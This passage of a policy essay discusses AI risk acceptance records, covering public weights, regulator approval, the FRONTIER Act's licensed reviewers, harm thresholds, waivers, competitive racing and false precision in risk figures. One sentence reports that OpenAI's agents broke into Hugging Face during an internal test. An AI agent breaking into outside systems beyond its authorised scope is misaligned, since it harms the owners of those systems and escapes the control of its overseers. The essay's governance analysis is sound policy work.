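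The expiry date works only if the company can withdraw the model, which it can do when the model runs on its own servers but not once the weights are public. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run it indefinitely and remove the filter. If the invented company published the weights and the same people kept asking without the filter, the model would answer all 10,000 harmful requests a month instead of 50. That would add up to almost 240,000 extra answers over two years, and the company could not stop them on day 60.

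A temporary acceptance therefore makes no sense for published weights. The company has to estimate the harm the model could do without its filter over its whole useful life, or meet the requirement some other way before publishing. Theft has the same effect as publication, so a record for a model on the company's own servers should also cover the risk that somebody steals the weights during the 60 days.

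### Government approval

Several people want a regulator, rather than the company, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). A company would then have to convince a regulator that its model was safe before releasing it.

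*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers this model along with those used for aircraft and nuclear power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, then separately approves the manufacture of copies. The paper argues that a similar system for AI would be constitutional in the United States, and that it could require developers to make a safety case before they begin development.

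Starting that early would cover the period before release, which approval at release does not. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when the company was not releasing anything. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing early approval in steps. Companies would first notify the government of their largest planned training runs. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually they might need permission, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

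Senate negotiators drafted a less demanding bill in September, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would not require companies to get permission first.

Sceptics mainly ask who would decide. The technology writer Ben Lorica is generally cautious about new AI rules but sees some practical value in requiring companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build their successors. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he asks who would set the criteria and who would judge whether a model was safe enough. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Gadinis objects to a regulator under White House control and prefers independent bodies that set standards and audit companies.

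Gadinis has a point, since the White House held up the FDA's vaccine guidance for two weeks before an election. But the FDA still made its two-month rule public, because it had expert staff, outside advisers and a standard it could publish. A new AI agency would need all three before its approval meant much.

The acceptance record would still be needed if a government had to approve AI models. The FDA has the strictest approval process of the regulators that these proposals would copy for AI, but Congress gave it a way to authorize products early in an emergency. An AI regulator would sooner or later be asked to allow a model's release before the tests were complete, perhaps to defend hospitals against attacks already under way. The official who agreed would need to record the same things as the invented company, but would have the advantage of earning nothing from the release.

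### Outside reviewers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would rely on private reviewers instead. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations". Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to hire one. The reviewer could see unredacted records at any time and would assess whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

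That test requires the central comparison in an acceptance record, which most AI law does not. The bill is weaker on reviewers' power to object. A reviewer who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. But the summary describes no veto for reviewers, and no similar referral when safeguards are inadequate but disaster is not imminent. At NASA, an objection automatically sends the decision to someone more senior, even when there is no emergency. Adding that rule to the bill would be a modest and probably valuable change.

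The bill also sets rules for the government's decision to stop a model that it doesn't apply to a company's decision to release one, which has no expiry date. An emergency order must state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. These rules would work well for an acceptance record.

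Critics have found other weaknesses in the bill. ARI, an advocacy group that considers it better than an earlier draft, objects that it would give employees no way to report violations and would override state safeguards. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this office in one line of its definitions, although the office would have to license the reviewers and write most of the detailed rules. Developers would also choose and presumably pay their own reviewers, so the bill would have GAO report every year on how independent the reviewers are.

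*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would put independent examiners inside the companies, as the government does with large banks and nuclear power plants. They could see a decision while staff were still making it, which would suit urgent releases better than a later review like METR's of Anthropic's February report. But examiners who work beside the same people for years may come to share their view of what is normal.

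The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, and argues that such a body's success would depend on the details of its design. For risk acceptance, the most important detail is whether a reviewer's objection changes who makes the decision.

### How much risk is too much?

An outside reviewer needs a standard to compare the risk with. In aviation, the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI companies choose their own limits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that government agencies and national laboratories publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. This would prevent a company from redefining a threshold as its models approached it, as Anthropic may have done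 with its threshold for new kinds of weapon.

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress uses similar figures to limit when the government could block a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics said the proposal would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts.

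That criticism is partly unfair. The figure determines when the government could use an exceptional power, and laws on negligence and crime still apply to a company that kills 49 people. But a threshold for a single incident misses harm that builds up slowly. If the invented release caused one break-in a week for years, it might never reach the threshold. The figure also sets how bad a disaster must be, but not how likely, so a company could not use it to decide whether a 1-in-1,000 chance was acceptable.

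Ziosi and colleagues list several unsettled questions about acceptance, including how companies could apply their criteria consistently enough for outsiders to compare them, and how to add up risks when some are much easier to measure than others. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The invented company would have to decide whether a model with a good filter against break-ins and a poor one against biological weapons could pass on average. It surely should not, because repairing a hospital's computers does nothing for the victims of a weapon. Averaging makes more sense when the same people bear both risks.

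The survey also includes the question of how companies should govern the internal use of new models, since outsiders know much less about those decisions than about releases. A record like the one above would work for internal use with few changes. "People exposed" would include the owners of any outside system the model could reach.

### Making exceptions normal

The shuttle programme is a good reason to distrust any form for granting exceptions to requirements. It had waivers for 3,233 critical parts, and a convenient procedure for granting them probably made each one feel routine. If an AI company has an easy way to get a missed requirement approved, its staff may start planning to miss requirements.

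But companies that do not record exceptions usually still make them. OpenAI ran its July hacking test without the safeguards of its public products, and it has not published any record of who accepted that risk. A form at least lets someone count the exceptions, and the count can itself be a warning. NASA now requires managers to track the combined effect of the risks they have accepted. It does not expect a full formal process for every minor risk, which helps keep the important ones visible.

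Renewals need the strictest rule. If the invented company renews its release for another 60 days, the record should show the new total of 600 extra harmful answers, not just the additional 300. The renewal needs approval from the board instead of the chief executive. If the filter still stops only 98% on day 120, the company should either end the release or admit that 98% is its real requirement and defend that figure in public.

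### A respectable way to race

A company could also use careful paperwork to make racing a competitor look responsible. It might write under "cost of waiting" that the competitor will launch in three weeks, then present the signed form as proof of diligence.

The record should therefore count only the harm that waiting would do to people outside the company, not lost sales. Under this rule, a competitor's launch often weakens the case for haste. If a rival will offer hospitals an equally good repair tool in three weeks, the invented company's early release helps them for only 21 of the 60 days and prevents about 3 break-ins instead of 8. The added risk might also shrink, because criminals could switch to the rival's model, but the company would need evidence about the rival's filter to claim this. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can usually get such evidence.

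The objection is partly right, because the record compares releasing this model now with releasing it in 60 days and leaves out whether anyone should build a model of this kind at all. A company could complete every form honestly while the whole industry moved too fast. Only governments, or a lawful agreement among the companies, can deal with that problem. Honest records would give governments better information, particularly if several companies admitted in the same year that they were proceeding with high absolute risk.

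### False precision

The number 300 looks more reliable than it is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers in risk assessments can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. An executive may remember "3 break-ins against 8" and forget that one of the figures behind it, the 1 in 100, was a guess.

Ratings in words, such as Anthropic's undefined "very low" and "low", have the same problem, though less obviously. If the 1 in 100 figure is written down, a critic can argue that it should be 1 in 50 and calculate that the vetted release would then be better.

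The record should mark each number as measured, estimated or guessed, and state how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. For the invented release, the vetted release becomes the better choice if the guess is wrong by a factor of only about 1.7. That gives a signatory a good reason to ask for another week of research on that number. NASA similarly expects analysis of an uncertainty that might affect the decision, but does not require detailed work on one that is clearly too small to matter.

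If nobody can defend even a rough figure, the entry should be "unknown". The company can treat the risk as high, as the US military does when a team skips required tests on its most dangerous software. In that case, the decision goes to the most senior signatory.
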